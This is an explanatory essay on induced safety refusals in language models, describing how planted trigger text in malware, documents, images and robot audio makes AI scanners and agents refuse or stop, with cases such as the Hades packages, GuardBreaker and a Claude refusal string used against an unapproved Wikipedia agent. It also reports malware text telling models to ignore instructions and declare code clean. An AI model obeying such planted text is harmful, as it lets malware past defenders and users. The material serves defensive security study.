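# Whether Exploitable Safety Refusals in Language Models Are a Safety Benefit

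## What is a safety refusal, and in what sense can it be exploited?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, decline some requests. Developers build this in because a model that can explain chemistry homework might also help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. A *safety refusal* occurs when the model, or the system around it, declines a request or cuts off an answer because it classifies the content as dangerous. In a chat window, the user sees a polite refusal, but the effect is harder to predict when the answer was meant for another program.

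Malware scanning is one example. Programmers build much of their software from packages that strangers publish in public registries, and many teams now have a language model read a suspicious package before they install it. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026), at the security company JFrog, analyzed a package designed to defeat this check. The malicious code was a familiar kind of long scrambled block that unpacks and runs itself on installation. A passage of plain English above it was made to resemble classified documents about weapon systems. The passage only had to provoke a refusal, so that nobody would get a report on the code below it, and it made no claim that the file was safe.

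Cohen gave the file to several models. Every Claude setup he tried blocked the analysis. Google's Gemini identified the malware when he used the chatbot, but blocked the response when he used the API, the interface for programs. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted passage and the malicious code. In the blocked cases, Cohen saw a correct analysis begin to appear before a safety layer replaced it with a refusal. He tested only one file on one date, and he expects the results to change as vendors update their products.

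The trick also has limits. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security firm Socket's assessment of a similar case. According to Socket, pattern-matching rules and checks on a program's behaviour still work, and the planted text mainly threatens scanners that show a file to a model first and do little to mark it as untrusted.

### Where a refusal comes from

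Some refusals come from the model's own training. A model first learns to predict text from a huge corpus that includes harmful material, and developers then train it further on human preferences. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes the usual method. Each training example consists of a request and two responses, one preferred and one not. For a harmful request, the preferred response can be a refusal and the other the harmful answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, these pairs train a separate reward model, whose scores are then used to train the language model. Direct preference optimization is simpler and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred response more probable and the other less probable, relative to a reference model. Both methods produce a learned tendency to refuse rather than a list of forbidden topics,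 so the model can wrongly refuse requests that only resemble the harmful ones in its training data. The refusal is an apology in ordinary prose, which a program has to recognize as a refusal from the wording.

A different mechanism, called a *safety classifier*, blocked Cohen's analyses. This is a separate, usually smaller model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and can block them, even when the main model is handling the request correctly. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the response a program then receives. It has HTTP status 200, the web's code for success, and a field that gives "refusal" as the reason the answer stopped. Another field may name the policy area, such as cyber or bio, or may be empty. The content is an empty list if the refusal comes before any output, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial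 text if it comes partway through. Anthropic also warns that benign security and life-science work can trigger the classifiers.

The system can also send the flagged request to a different model, often a less capable one. This is called *safety routing*, and each instance is a *fallback*. In the chat apps, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, users see a notice about the switch and a label naming the model that answered. Programs that use the API get the plain refusal until their developers configure a fallback. A company can also choose not to notify users. Anthropic's policy for one group of requests was at first to limit the quality of the answer without telling the user, and the company made the fallback visible after an outcry that the programmer Simon Willison recorded.

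A single product can combine several of these. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes layering trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and after-the-fact abuse detection.

Anthropic's classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, web search results and material from connected services. This coverage is the most important detail for exploitation, because it means that text the user never typed, and may never have seen, can cause a refusal.

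### Two errors and two attacks

Any filter that sorts requests into harmful and harmless makes two kinds of error. It lets some harmful requests through (false negatives) and stops some harmless ones (false positives). A false positive with no attacker involved is a *false refusal*. For example, a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for may be refused. Professionals get false refusals too. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) counted refusals to 12.2% of 2,390 requests from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition.

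*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) pointed out that attackers can exploit either error and that research had concentrated on the first.

| Error | With no attacker | How an attacker exploits it | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful request gets through | The filter misses it by chance | *Bypass*, or jailbreak: a user disguises a request to get help that the safeguards are meant to withhold | The people against whom the user turns that help |
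| A harmless request gets stopped | False refusal | *Induced refusal*: a third party deliberately provokes a refusal in someone else's use of a model | The user whose tool stops working |

Attackers usually induce a refusal with *trigger text*, which they plant in a file, page or message for the model to read. Zhang, Xiong and Mao treat the safeguard as a function that returns 1 for unsafe content and 0 for safe content. The attacker's aim is to find an addition that changes the result from 0 to 1 for every harmless prompt a user might send. Against Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety classifier, they found additions of about 30 characters that blocked more than 97% of requests. The attack relied on two strong assumptions, that the attacker had access to the classifier's internal parameters and could insert text into the victim's prompts.

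Other attacks require less of the attacker. Many AI systems look up documents before they answer, and anyone can contribute to some of their sources. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who adds one document to such a source. The attack succeeds if the system retrieves the document for a harmless question and the model then refuses to answer. The attacker needs no access to the target system's internals.

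### Why one threshold cannot fix both errors

A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the score above which the system blocks requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the chosen threshold blocks 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, the system then blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones. A higher threshold would let through many of those 4,995 harmless requests but also some of the 95 harmful ones, and a lower threshold would block more of both. As long as the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

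The same trade-off exists in robots that take spoken input. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes an attacker who hides a cheap loudspeaker and plays short safety warnings that make the robot stop. Instructing the robot to ignore the fake warnings would also make it ignore real ones.

Developers can vary the refusal threshold by user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more borderline requests from people flagged as potentially high-risk. The trade-off remains, but more of the false refusals then affect accounts that have already given some reason for suspicion.

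A better classifier instead separates the scores of harmful and harmless prompts more widely. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) compared detectors at a threshold where each one stops 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. One existing detector caught almost none of the jailbreaks optimized against it. The paper's new detector, which tracks how a prompt's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer inside the model, caught 95% of jailbreaks and 85% of those optimized to evade it. It stopped only 2% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. The models tested were small and old, so the results are weak evidence about current products, but they show that a better detector can both miss fewer jailbreaks and stop fewer harmless prompts.

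You cannot tell from a single refusal rate whether a model has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or has just become stricter. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that increase may come from greater strictness, since OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. The announcement gives no matching figure for harmless requests, which would help separate the two effects.

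Average false positive rates understate the problem of induced refusals, because they describe ordinary traffic and attackers look for the exceptions. A classifier that stops only one harmless request in a thousand is still a poor safeguard against this attack if anyone can create such a request at will. In the JFrog case, the classifier may have been right about the planted passage, which did look like weapons material. But the passage was not grounds to refuse a user who wanted to know whether a file was malware. To avoid this error, a classifier has to consider who wrote the text and what the user wants done with it.

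### Prompt injection, and what happens after the refusal

Language models have trouble telling the author of a text apart from the user. *Prompt injection* is text within the material a model reads that acts on the model as if it were an instruction or request. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides text in a CV instructing the model to approve it for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one run of text and enforces no security boundary between them.

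Cohen compares this to SQL injection, an old attack in which a database runs text as a command when the website meant to store it as data. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data strictly separate, while a language model has no such separation to enforce. He therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection. He seems to be right, so a defence against trigger text that relies on labelling the file as data will reduce the risk but not remove it.

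Trigger text also works if the model or its classifier merely reacts to it as dangerous, whereas the hidden line in the CV works only if the model obeys it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that in such indirect attacks the attacker is a third party and the victim is often the user. Its examples of attacks on availability include slow background tasks, disabled features and garbled output, but not provoked safety refusals, although Zhang, Xiong and Mao had described the idea the year before.

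The damage a refusal does depends on the program that receives it. When a check gives no result, a system that *fails open* lets the item through, and one that *fails closed* holds it back. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, treats failing open as a flaw and attributes it to the wish to keep a product running with little administration and support. A rule reproduced by STIG Viewer (2014) requires that a firewall, if it fails for any reason, either stop forwarding traffic altogether or keep enforcing its configured policies.

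The scanner Cohen warns about fails open because it treats "no answer" as "nothing found". A Claude refusal comes with a success code and sometimes with empty content, so a program that checks only for errors could log the file as scanned, with no findings. Zscaler, another security company, advises teams to escalate any file that a scanner refuses to analyse, and never to clear it. This closes the gap the malware author was trying to exploit, but it also lets anyone who can slip trigger text into a legitimate package get that package held back, or overload analysts with files to check by hand. That trade-off is probably worthwhile for a malware scanner, but less so where the stoppage itself does harm, as it could in a hospital.

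### An older version of the problem

Security engineers knew this pattern long before language models. Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords to stop intruders from guessing indefinitely, but this also lets anyone who knows a username lock out its owner. MITRE's *CAPEC-2*, an entry in a catalogue of attack patterns, calls this "Inducing Account Lockout" and gives the example of eBay, which displayed the highest bidder's user ID. In the last minutes of an auction, a rival could enter three wrong passwords under that ID, lock the bidder out and then place a higher bid that the victim could not counter.

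MITRE advises designers to take the IP address of login attempts into account as well as the username, without recommending that they give up lockouts. More generally, it advises them to consider how security features can be "made to turn on themselves". A separate MITRE entry lists the threshold problem, where lockouts are too restrictive and too easy to trigger, as a weakness in its own right.

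Account lockouts differ from safety refusals in several ways. A website can count wrong passwords exactly, but there is no equivalent count for dangerous content. The locked-out bidder finds out about the lockout, whereas a team whose scanner fails open may not notice the failure. The biggest difference is that a lockout protects the person it inconveniences, while a safety refusal mostly protects other people from the user. A user inconvenienced by an induced refusal therefore often gets little of the benefit, and usually cannot switch the safeguard off.

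### Two ways to read the question

Whether exploitable refusals are a safety benefit can mean two things. On the first reading, exploitability is a defect, and the question is whether refusals do more good than harm despite it, as account lockouts presumably do. The answer depends on how much harm refusals still prevent when some attackers can bypass them, how much legitimate work they block, and how often people trigger them on purpose.

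On the other reading, the question is whether exploitability is ever useful in itself. If any stranger can halt a robot by shouting a warning, a saboteur can halt it with a hidden loudspeaker, but a bystander can also stop it before it hurts someone. Planting trigger text might similarly let a person stop someone else's AI system from being used against them.

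## How have attackers used refusals against other people's AI tools?

Until the spring of 2026, anyone who could add text to Claude's input could stop it with a line that Anthropic had published. Malware authors then tried to achieve a similar effect with text about weapons. Security companies have described the planted text in detail but have rarely identified a tool that failed because of it.

### Anthropic's test string

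Programs built on Claude have to handle refusals that cut off an answer partway and include no message for the user. Testing this with prompts that actually break the rules is awkward and unreliable, so in September 2025 Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* offered a fixed string that developers could send to Claude to get a refusal on demand.

The string had the same effect when somebody else supplied it. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists the ways it could reach a model: a form whose contents go into the prompt, a document the system retrieves, a log file or other tool output, or a shared chat. Frichette calls this a risk in how developers integrate Claude, not a vulnerability in Claude itself, because the problem arises when a program passes on untrusted text without safeguards. That seems only partly right, since Anthropic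 had built a test feature that responded to text from strangers and later removed the behaviour on its side.

One planted string could also keep causing refusals, because a chat program normally resends the whole conversation to the model with each new message. As long as the string is in that history, the model refuses every later request, even if the user has changed the subject. Anthropic told developers to remove or change the refused turn before continuing, and the tool remained unusable until someone did.

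The most worrying targets were tools that check other people's work. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes an automated audit in which a model reads a submitted document or source code and decides which checks to run. If the submission contains the string, the model stops before choosing any checks, so the audit collects no evidence, and its record can look like a normal completion. Frichette adds that users could plant the string in their own sessions to escape an automated compliance check. Anthropic warns in its current documentation that a refused request in a batch job comes back marked as succeeded, so ordinary refusals are still easy to mistake for normal completions.

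Security researchers began discussing the string publicly in January 2026. Lizzie Moratti, who posts as morattisec, wrote that Claude seemed to stop when given a link to the documentation page and asked what it was. Moratti expected that someone could put the string in malware to prevent analysis. Frichette's page lists one real-world example of such malware, with no information on whether it stopped any scanner. Others saw defensive uses for the string, including a blogger who added it to every page of a site to keep Claude away.

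The best-documented use was on Wikipedia. In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing and creating articles, mostly about AI safety and long-term forecasting. Volunteers flagged the writing as AI-generated, and the account disclosed that it was an AI agent built with Claude. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an editor responded by placing the test string on the account's talk page, where users discuss each other's edits. The agent stopped responding, and another editor blocked the account.

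Less than a week later the agent was answering questions on its talk page, which blocked accounts can usually still edit. An editor tried the string again, but it had no effect. The agent's software was public, and an editor who searched its history found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

*The Refusal String Attack*, a post on the agent's blog published under TomWikiAssist's name, describes the first failure from the target's side. A scheduled program kept fetching the talk page, and each time the session ended without an error message, though the logs showed violations of Anthropic's usage policy. That made the agent's activity look like the problem, so the first attempted fix was to remove its Wikipedia task. The sessions kept ending, probably because the saved history from earlier runs already contained the string. Finding the cause took twelve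 hours. The operator then changed the software to replace the string before it reached the model, and cleared the history.

An AI model wrote this account, so details such as the twelve hours deserve some caution. Another post on the blog, *The Interrogation* (2026), states that the string does not affect the agent's responses, which can only be true of the second attempt. But The Wikipedian gives the same outline, in which the string worked once and then failed after a change to the code. So the string did stop a working tool that belonged to someone else. Because a volunteer planted it to stop an unapproved bot, the case is poor evidence about what criminals did with the same method.

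According to Frichette, Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, and the string no longer triggered a refusal. The string had also been removed from the documentation, which by mid-May was titled *Streaming refusals*. The instruction to reset the conversation stayed, because an ordinary refusal has the same lasting effect. The patch removed a trigger that worked every time, but it could not rule out the less predictable method Olejnik had already named, which is to use text that the classifiers are supposed to react to.

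### The Hades packages

In June, malware authors used that kind of text. Their malware belonged to the Shai-Hulud family, which first appeared in September 2025. Shai-Hulud steals credentials from programmers' computers and can use them to publish infected versions of more packages. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* links the earlier waves with high confidence to a criminal group known as TeamPCP. Zscaler is less sure who was behind the later waves, because the group released the worm's full source code for anyone to reuse on 12 May 2026.

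On 8 June, attackers took less than a minute to publish infected versions of six bioinformatics packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Raj (2026) analyzed the malicious file for the security company Endor Labs in *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*. The file's first 99 lines are a comment, which a computer skips when it runs the program. The comment is made to look like a classified briefing and contains a request for instructions on making biological and nuclear weapons. The working code, on line 101, unpacks a program that collects access keys for cloud services, code repositories, password managers and AI coding tools.

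The six packages were part of a larger wave that security companies called Hades, after the mythological names the attackers gave to the places where they stored stolen data. Socket had reported 37 malicious package files across 19 packages the day before, according to SC Media. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* added 23 more files, for a total of 60 across 37 packages. Some packages were infected versions of real scientific tools, while others imitated popular packages under slightly misspelt names. The planted comment may not have been in all 60 files, because at least one package, which posed as an add-on for the AI framework LangChain, came without the file that carries it.

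Socket concluded that the comment was meant to make a model refuse before it reached the malware. It might also confuse the model, or lead it to classify the file too early. The comment comes before everything else in the file and does nothing when the program runs, which supports this view. When Cohen tested models on a Shai-Hulud sample with similar text, some refused.

It is much harder to show that the trick helped the attackers. None of these reports names a scanner that let a Hades package through because of the comment. Socket called the technique "not a magical bypass", because conventional detection still works.

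Endor Labs says it had all six bioinformatics packages quarantined within 30 minutes of publication. The attackers had uploaded the Python packages with a JavaScript tool, one obvious warning sign that a defender can notice without a language model. Raj found that stolen data still began to arrive in the attackers' storage within about 20 minutes. But the thefts aren't evidence that the planted comment worked, because anyone who installed a package without scanning it would have lost credentials with or without the comment.

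### Asking for a clean verdict, or for none

StepSecurity, another security company, reported instead that the text at the top of the Hades file tells any model reading it to ignore the code, classify the package as verified and clean, and write a reassuring report. The Hacker News and Zscaler repeated this reading. Zscaler listed a provoked refusal only as another way an AI scanner could fail.

Both companies' lists of infected packages include version 0.8.101 of ensmallen, a package for machine learning on graphs. The passage Raj quotes from that version contains a request for weapons instructions, and Cohen also notes that the text in his sample never requests a safe verdict. StepSecurity and Endor Labs also disagree about which part of ensmallen starts the malware, so they may have examined different builds. The text is also long enough that it could both provoke a refusal and request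 a safe verdict. But on the published evidence, I think the main aim was probably a refusal, because the quoted wording would be a very odd way to request a safe verdict.

Attackers had been trying to get AI tools to label malicious code as safe for at least a year. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described a malware prototype from June 2025 that contained a passage telling AI models to ignore their previous instructions. The attack failed against some of the models Check Point tried. The Stack, a technology news site, tested the same passage and got a false all-clear from ChatGPT 4o and Perplexity's Sonar, while Claude did not follow the instructions. The passage consistently failed in production systems with even basic checks. In March 2026, the internet company Cloudflare found scripts on its own platform whose comments contained notices to AI systems. Cloudflare's *Adversarial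 deception* (2026) describes these as attempts to get malicious code misclassified.

Developers can train models to distrust instructions in files, which makes a request for a clean verdict less effective. That training may not help against a provoked refusal, because a separate classifier can block the answer even when the model has understood the trick, as in Cohen's tests.

On the other hand, a false clean verdict is harder to notice than a refusal because it looks like any other successful scan. A refusal leaves a gap that a well-designed scanner can detect and pass to a person, so an attacker who provokes one is relying on the defender having built the scanner carelessly. Zscaler points out that the two methods have the same result if the scanner fails open, meaning that it lets content through when a scan fails.

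Attackers can also prevent a verdict without provoking a refusal. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) mentions a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, whose main file repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times. The attacker apparently wanted to fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, so that it never got to the malicious script further down. Changing the refusal threshold would not prevent this, so safety refusals are only one of an AI scanner's weaknesses.

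### GuardBreaker

In the summer of 2026, the Slovak security company ESET found a much shorter piece of trigger text, which it named GuardBreaker. ESET announced the discovery on the social network X, and Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* reported it on 31 August. ESET published a fuller report on 10 September.

The text was a request for help making a nuclear weapon. It was in a comment in a Windows script written in VBScript and had no effect on what the script did. The script downloaded and installed MATCHBOIL, a program that brings more malware onto a computer. ESET attributes it to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that typically targets the transport and energy sectors, and says the group used the script early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. According to Help Net Security, researchers had previously seen UAC-0099 break into networks and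 pass selected victims to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

GuardBreaker differs from Hades because UAC-0099 had a particular target, whereas anyone could install the Hades packages and their creators could expect many different scanners to read the file. ESET takes the comment as a sign that the group thought the target's defences might include an AI system. It also notes that in other recent attacks the group's malware looked for IDA and Wireshark, which analysts use to examine software and network traffic.

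The group's habits make ESET's reading of its intentions plausible, but they are weaker evidence of what it knew about the target's security tools. Adding a comment takes almost no effort, so UAC-0099 could have included it just in case a language model read the script.

There is no public evidence that the technique worked. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) noted in early September that public reporting had not identified any AI model or security product that it had defeated. ESET's report does not name one either, or say whether the target used an AI scanner. A scanner may still have failed without anyone noticing, as one that fails open would. But a model could also easily recognize a short, blunt request in a comment as irrelevant to the script around it.

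ESET expects attackers to try variations on this method. They could present malicious code as confidential information to make a model less likely to examine it, or steer an AI agent towards steps that need a person's approval and exploit the delay. By October, security researchers were treating such methods as a separate category. Fetterman's (2026) survey for Cisco's threat-research group Talos, *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, calls them "AI-analysis evasion". The term covers any real-world technique that malware authors develop to obstruct or defeat automated AI analysis, including those meant to make a model refuse, wrongly report that code is safe, or run out of context space.

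## Why does planted text make a model refuse, and how reliably?

A language model cannot dependably tell whether a request came from its user or from a file it is analyzing. All prompt injection relies on this weakness, and it means that a request for weapons instructions planted in a suspicious file can affect the model's answer. A human security analyst who found the same request would note it as odd and read on, knowing that it didn't come from the colleague who assigned the work. Whether the model refuses or just mentions the request in its report depends on the safety systems inside and around it.

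A safety classifier is the simpler case, because it tends to flag weapons content no matter who wrote it. According to Cohen, the text's position doesn't matter to a classifier that scores the whole input at once, so a passage at the end of the file would also cause a block. The malware author probably put the passage first because some tools read a file in order and others, according to the analysis Schneier quotes, send a model only the beginning.

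The model's own refusals are harder to explain, because a capable model can often identify a planted passage as irrelevant to the user's question. These refusals result partly from how models learn to refuse.

### How refusal attaches to harmless wording

Safety training shows a model harmful requests paired with refusals. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) use the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as satisfied customers. The deception is harmful, but the request also has harmless parts, such as making a video and the phrase "can you help me". The model learns to refuse the whole request, and the training example doesn't show which words called for the refusal. Xue and colleagues call the harmless parts *refusal triggers*. These triggers are a by-product of training, unlike the trigger text that attackers plant.

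Developers try to limit the damage by mixing in harmless requests with helpful answers. Training then minimizes a weighted sum of two errors:

total loss = α × (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering harmless requests)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 only the refusals count, and a lower α gives more weight to the helpful answers.

Xue and colleagues tested what a model had learned from harmful requests by having GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each one and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request about opening the cabinet legally and securely. GPT-4o then reworded the result in three steps, each further from the original. The last version didn't mention the cabinet and was only a question about safely obtaining documents in an office. The researchers gave all the versions to an "uncensored"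 variant of Llama 3, which refuses very little, before and after they gave it new safety training.

| Harmless request | Refused before training | Refused after training, α = 0.2 | Refused after training, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed, other wording kept | 4% | 71% | 100% |
| Reworded, same content | 3% | 71% | 100% |
| One detail dropped | 3% | 64% | 100% |
| Several details dropped | 2% | 45% | 96% |

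The last column is not very informative, since a model trained only on refusals may refuse almost anything. The pattern is clearer at α = 0.2, where refusals fell from 71% to 45% as the wording moved away from the harmful originals. The model often refused prompts just because they resembled harmful examples, even when the harmful intent was gone.

The researchers found a similar pattern inside a Llama 2 model. They used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, to compare the model's internal representations of harmless test questions and refusal triggers. On average, the questions the model refused were closer to the triggers than the questions it answered.

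The triggers then served as the harmless half of the training data. The Llama 3 variant had refused 96% of a set of school maths problems when that half consisted of about 22,000 general-purpose examples, but it refused 1% when they were replaced with 248 examples built from the triggers. It also complied with 8% of the harmful requests on one benchmark instead of 1%, though it had complied with 86% before any safety training. The change helped less with harmless questions chosen because they look harmful, 59% of which the model still refused.

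These were small, old models, and the study counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. Commercial systems show signs of the same problem. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse routine biology questions more often than test questions with a hidden biosecurity risk. LatchBio could not separate the effect of classifiers from the effects of other parts of these systems, but the result is what you would expect if refusals depended more on alarming vocabulary than on actual danger.

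An attacker can plant openly harmful text and doesn't need harmless cues. The study is relevant because it shows models refusing because of wording, with too little regard for what the user wants. If a model can refuse a question about filing cabinets because it sounds like burglary, a planted request for weapons instructions could plausibly make it refuse to check a file for malware. Planted text doesn't always cause a refusal, even in weak models. In *Acoda* (2026), a study of ways to shield code from AI analysis, two small code models refused in fewer than half of the runs when the code contained alarming text.

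### Two tests of commercial models that disagree

The most direct evidence on commercial products is still Cohen's June 2026 test with a Shai-Hulud file. Every Claude setup, including the chatbot, the API and the coding agent Claude Code, blocked the analysis, as did Gemini's API. Gemini's chatbot, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen identified the malware.

In the blocked cases, a refusal replaced the models' answers after they had already pointed out the suspicious code, the scrambling and the planted passage. This timing suggests either that a classifier was checking the output, and the model's description of the weapons text may have triggered it, or that a check on the input finished only after the model had begun to write.

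Cohen concludes that the results depended on whether a separate safety layer screened the file before the model analyzed it, not on which model was smarter. Gemini's two results support this explanation, but ChatGPT fits it less well because OpenAI also describes using classifiers around its models. ChatGPT seems more likely to have had safeguards that scored the file differently than to have had none.

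He does not report testing the same file without the planted weapons text, so we can't tell how much difference that text made. Anthropic warns that legitimate security work can trigger its classifiers, so the malware itself may have caused some of the blocks. The weapons text is still the more likely cause, because it closely resembles what the classifiers are built to catch.

A small study from earlier that spring provides contrary evidence. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) tried various ways of making Claude Opus 4.6 misread JavaScript code, most of it from a program that draws a network of connected points. He mainly studied misleading variable names, but he also inserted text with no function in the program, including passages about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The weapons text had no effect. In all seven tests with different kinds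 of inert material, Claude dismissed the material as dead code or prompt injection. He ran each version only once, in Claude Code.

Working code had a stronger effect. When Guzmán Lorenzo added functions that behaved like parts of real malware, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each refused in all three runs through the API. Alarming names were not enough. Claude identified a function named after credential theft as ordinary geometry because it only calculated a distance. This response was more discriminating than the one Xue and colleagues found in small models.

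The wording of the user's request also mattered. Claude analyzed a harmless scrambled program in all five runs when asked plainly, but refused in all five when the request presented the job as security work. Guzmán Lorenzo counted refusals by searching the replies for words such as "malware", which a normal security report might also contain. He also read ten of the replies and reached the same result as the search each time.

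His results also varied with the setting. Claude Code analyzed a file that combined malware functions with misleading names in a single run, but all five runs through the API ended in refusals. When he scrambled the malware functions, Claude Code treated the file as a forensic puzzle and unpacked all of it. This is encouraging because malware scanners routinely encounter scrambled code, but it also comes from a single run.

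Opus 4.6 recognized the weapons text as irrelevant, and the Claude model in Cohen's test apparently did too before the safety layer cut it off. The difference between the two tests' results is probably due to the classifier, which reacted in June but not in the spring.

Several things could explain that. Anthropic may have changed its classifiers in between, or Cohen may have used a newer model with different classifiers. Cohen's file also opened with a long block of text that imitated classified documents, which a classifier may score higher than a few strings in a drawing program. His file contained real malware too, so a classifier may have reacted to the combination. How they accessed the model can't be the whole explanation, because both men used Claude Code.

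A fairly simple experiment would help explain these refusals. Someone could submit a malicious file and a harmless one to the same model version, each with and without the planted passage, and repeat every combination a few dozen times. The four refusal rates would show how much the passage contributes and whether it works without the malware.

### Attacks tuned to one model

Laboratory studies measured induced refusals long before anyone found trigger text in the Hades packages. The studies report high success rates, but mostly for attackers who could examine their target closely.

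Zhang and colleagues reached their figure of more than 97% on Llama Guard 3 with an automated search. The search started with an openly harmful request, repeatedly replaced or deleted words, and kept versions that were shorter and less obviously harmful but still caused a block. An attacker who could only send queries and see the responses succeeded about 85% of the time when the text was added at the end of the user's prompt and 51% when it was added at a random position.

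Commercial models were much less vulnerable. The same kind of query-only search blocked at most 16% of requests to GPT-4o, and strings tuned on Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning protects GPT-4o from meaningless strings, but they did not test this, and GPT-4o normally answers without a separate reasoning stage.

They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 20 doctored examples, after which an innocent-looking sentence in the prompt made it refuse 78% of requests. GPT-4o refused 12.5% in the same attack. This attack requires access to the model's training, which the author of a malicious package wouldn't normally have.

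Attackers can more easily plant text in systems that look up documents before answering. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) added a single "blocker" document to collections of millions of web pages or Wikipedia passages. They did not need to know which model the system used, but they could send it the target question repeatedly and revise the document until the system stopped answering. Across six small and medium-sized open models, the blockers prevented answers to between 28% and 73% of questions. These figures include replies citing a lack of information as well as safety refusals.

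Blocker documents tuned on those models stopped at most 13% of answers from larger or commercial models. In a small test with ten questions per model, documents tuned directly against the commercial model stopped 10% of answers from GPT-4o and 30% from Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Shafran and colleagues also tested StruQ, a defence related to labelling a file as data. It trains a model to ignore instructions inside the material it processes. With the small model Mistral and 20 questions, StruQ cut the success rate of a planted instruction to refuse on safety grounds from 70% to 25%. But the success rate of the tuned blocker, which contained no instruction, rose from 25% to 65%. A stricter method, SecAlign, reduced the rates to 5% for the instruction and 15% for the tuned blocker. Training a model to ignore instructions in a file therefore does not necessarily stop other text in the file from making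 it refuse.

More cautious models may be easier to jam. Among the three smallest models that Shafran and colleagues could compare on a public trustworthiness benchmark, Llama 2 had the best overall score and was also the most vulnerable to blockers. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in successive versions of Llama Guard. With the added string at a random position, their attack blocked 54% of requests on the first version and 84% on the third.

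Images can also carry an attack. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made slight changes to ordinary photographs so that a safety classifier's internal representation of them resembled that of violent or sexual pictures. If someone downloaded such a photograph and asked an AI service to edit it, the service would report a policy violation. The attack succeeded 76% to 86% of the time on four open classifiers, with user requests that the researchers had not used to prepare the images. Compressing the image, as many services do anyway, reduced one success rate only from 78% to 71%.

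The attacker could also choose which violation the classifier reports. Shi and colleagues got Llama Guard 3 Vision to label harmless photographs as violent crime about 81% of the time. If the service penalizes accounts for repeated violations, such a label could hurt a user more than a refusal. But photographs prepared for one classifier worked on the other three less than 4% of the time, so the attacker has to know which classifier the service uses and have a copy of it. Shi and colleagues note that a company attacking a competitor might welcome this limit, because the images would not affect its own service.

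### False alarms that need no tuning

By contrast, the attacker in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* needs no access to the model and no technical skill. Steinberg and Gal simulated a household robot that chooses an action based on a picture of the room, the conversation so far and a transcript of nearby sounds. They added short safety warnings to the transcript and tested four models from Google, OpenAI and two Chinese developers under seven sets of instructions.

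Single warnings stopped the robot between 2% and 34% of the time, averaged over all models and instructions. In longer conversations, the rate reached 98% in the worst case. Two different warnings worked two to four times as well as the same warning repeated, apparently because the models treated each as confirmation of the other. The models used the camera to some extent. A warning about a child nearby, which the picture could contradict, succeeded only 2% of the time, compared with 11% for a warning about a fault hidden inside the motor.

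Instructions to distrust the audio weakened the robot's response to real hazards and did not always keep it working. In some cases, the robot no longer halted but kept acknowledging the warning or calling for human help.

Steinberg and Gal then removed the safety training from one of the models, Qwen3-VL, and the attack's success rate changed by less than one percentage point. Unlike the attacks on chatbots and scanners, the attack on robots exploited the model's ordinary ability to follow urgent instructions and reason about danger, not a learned habit of refusal, so a developer could not fix it by making the model refuse less.

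### Exhausting the safeguard

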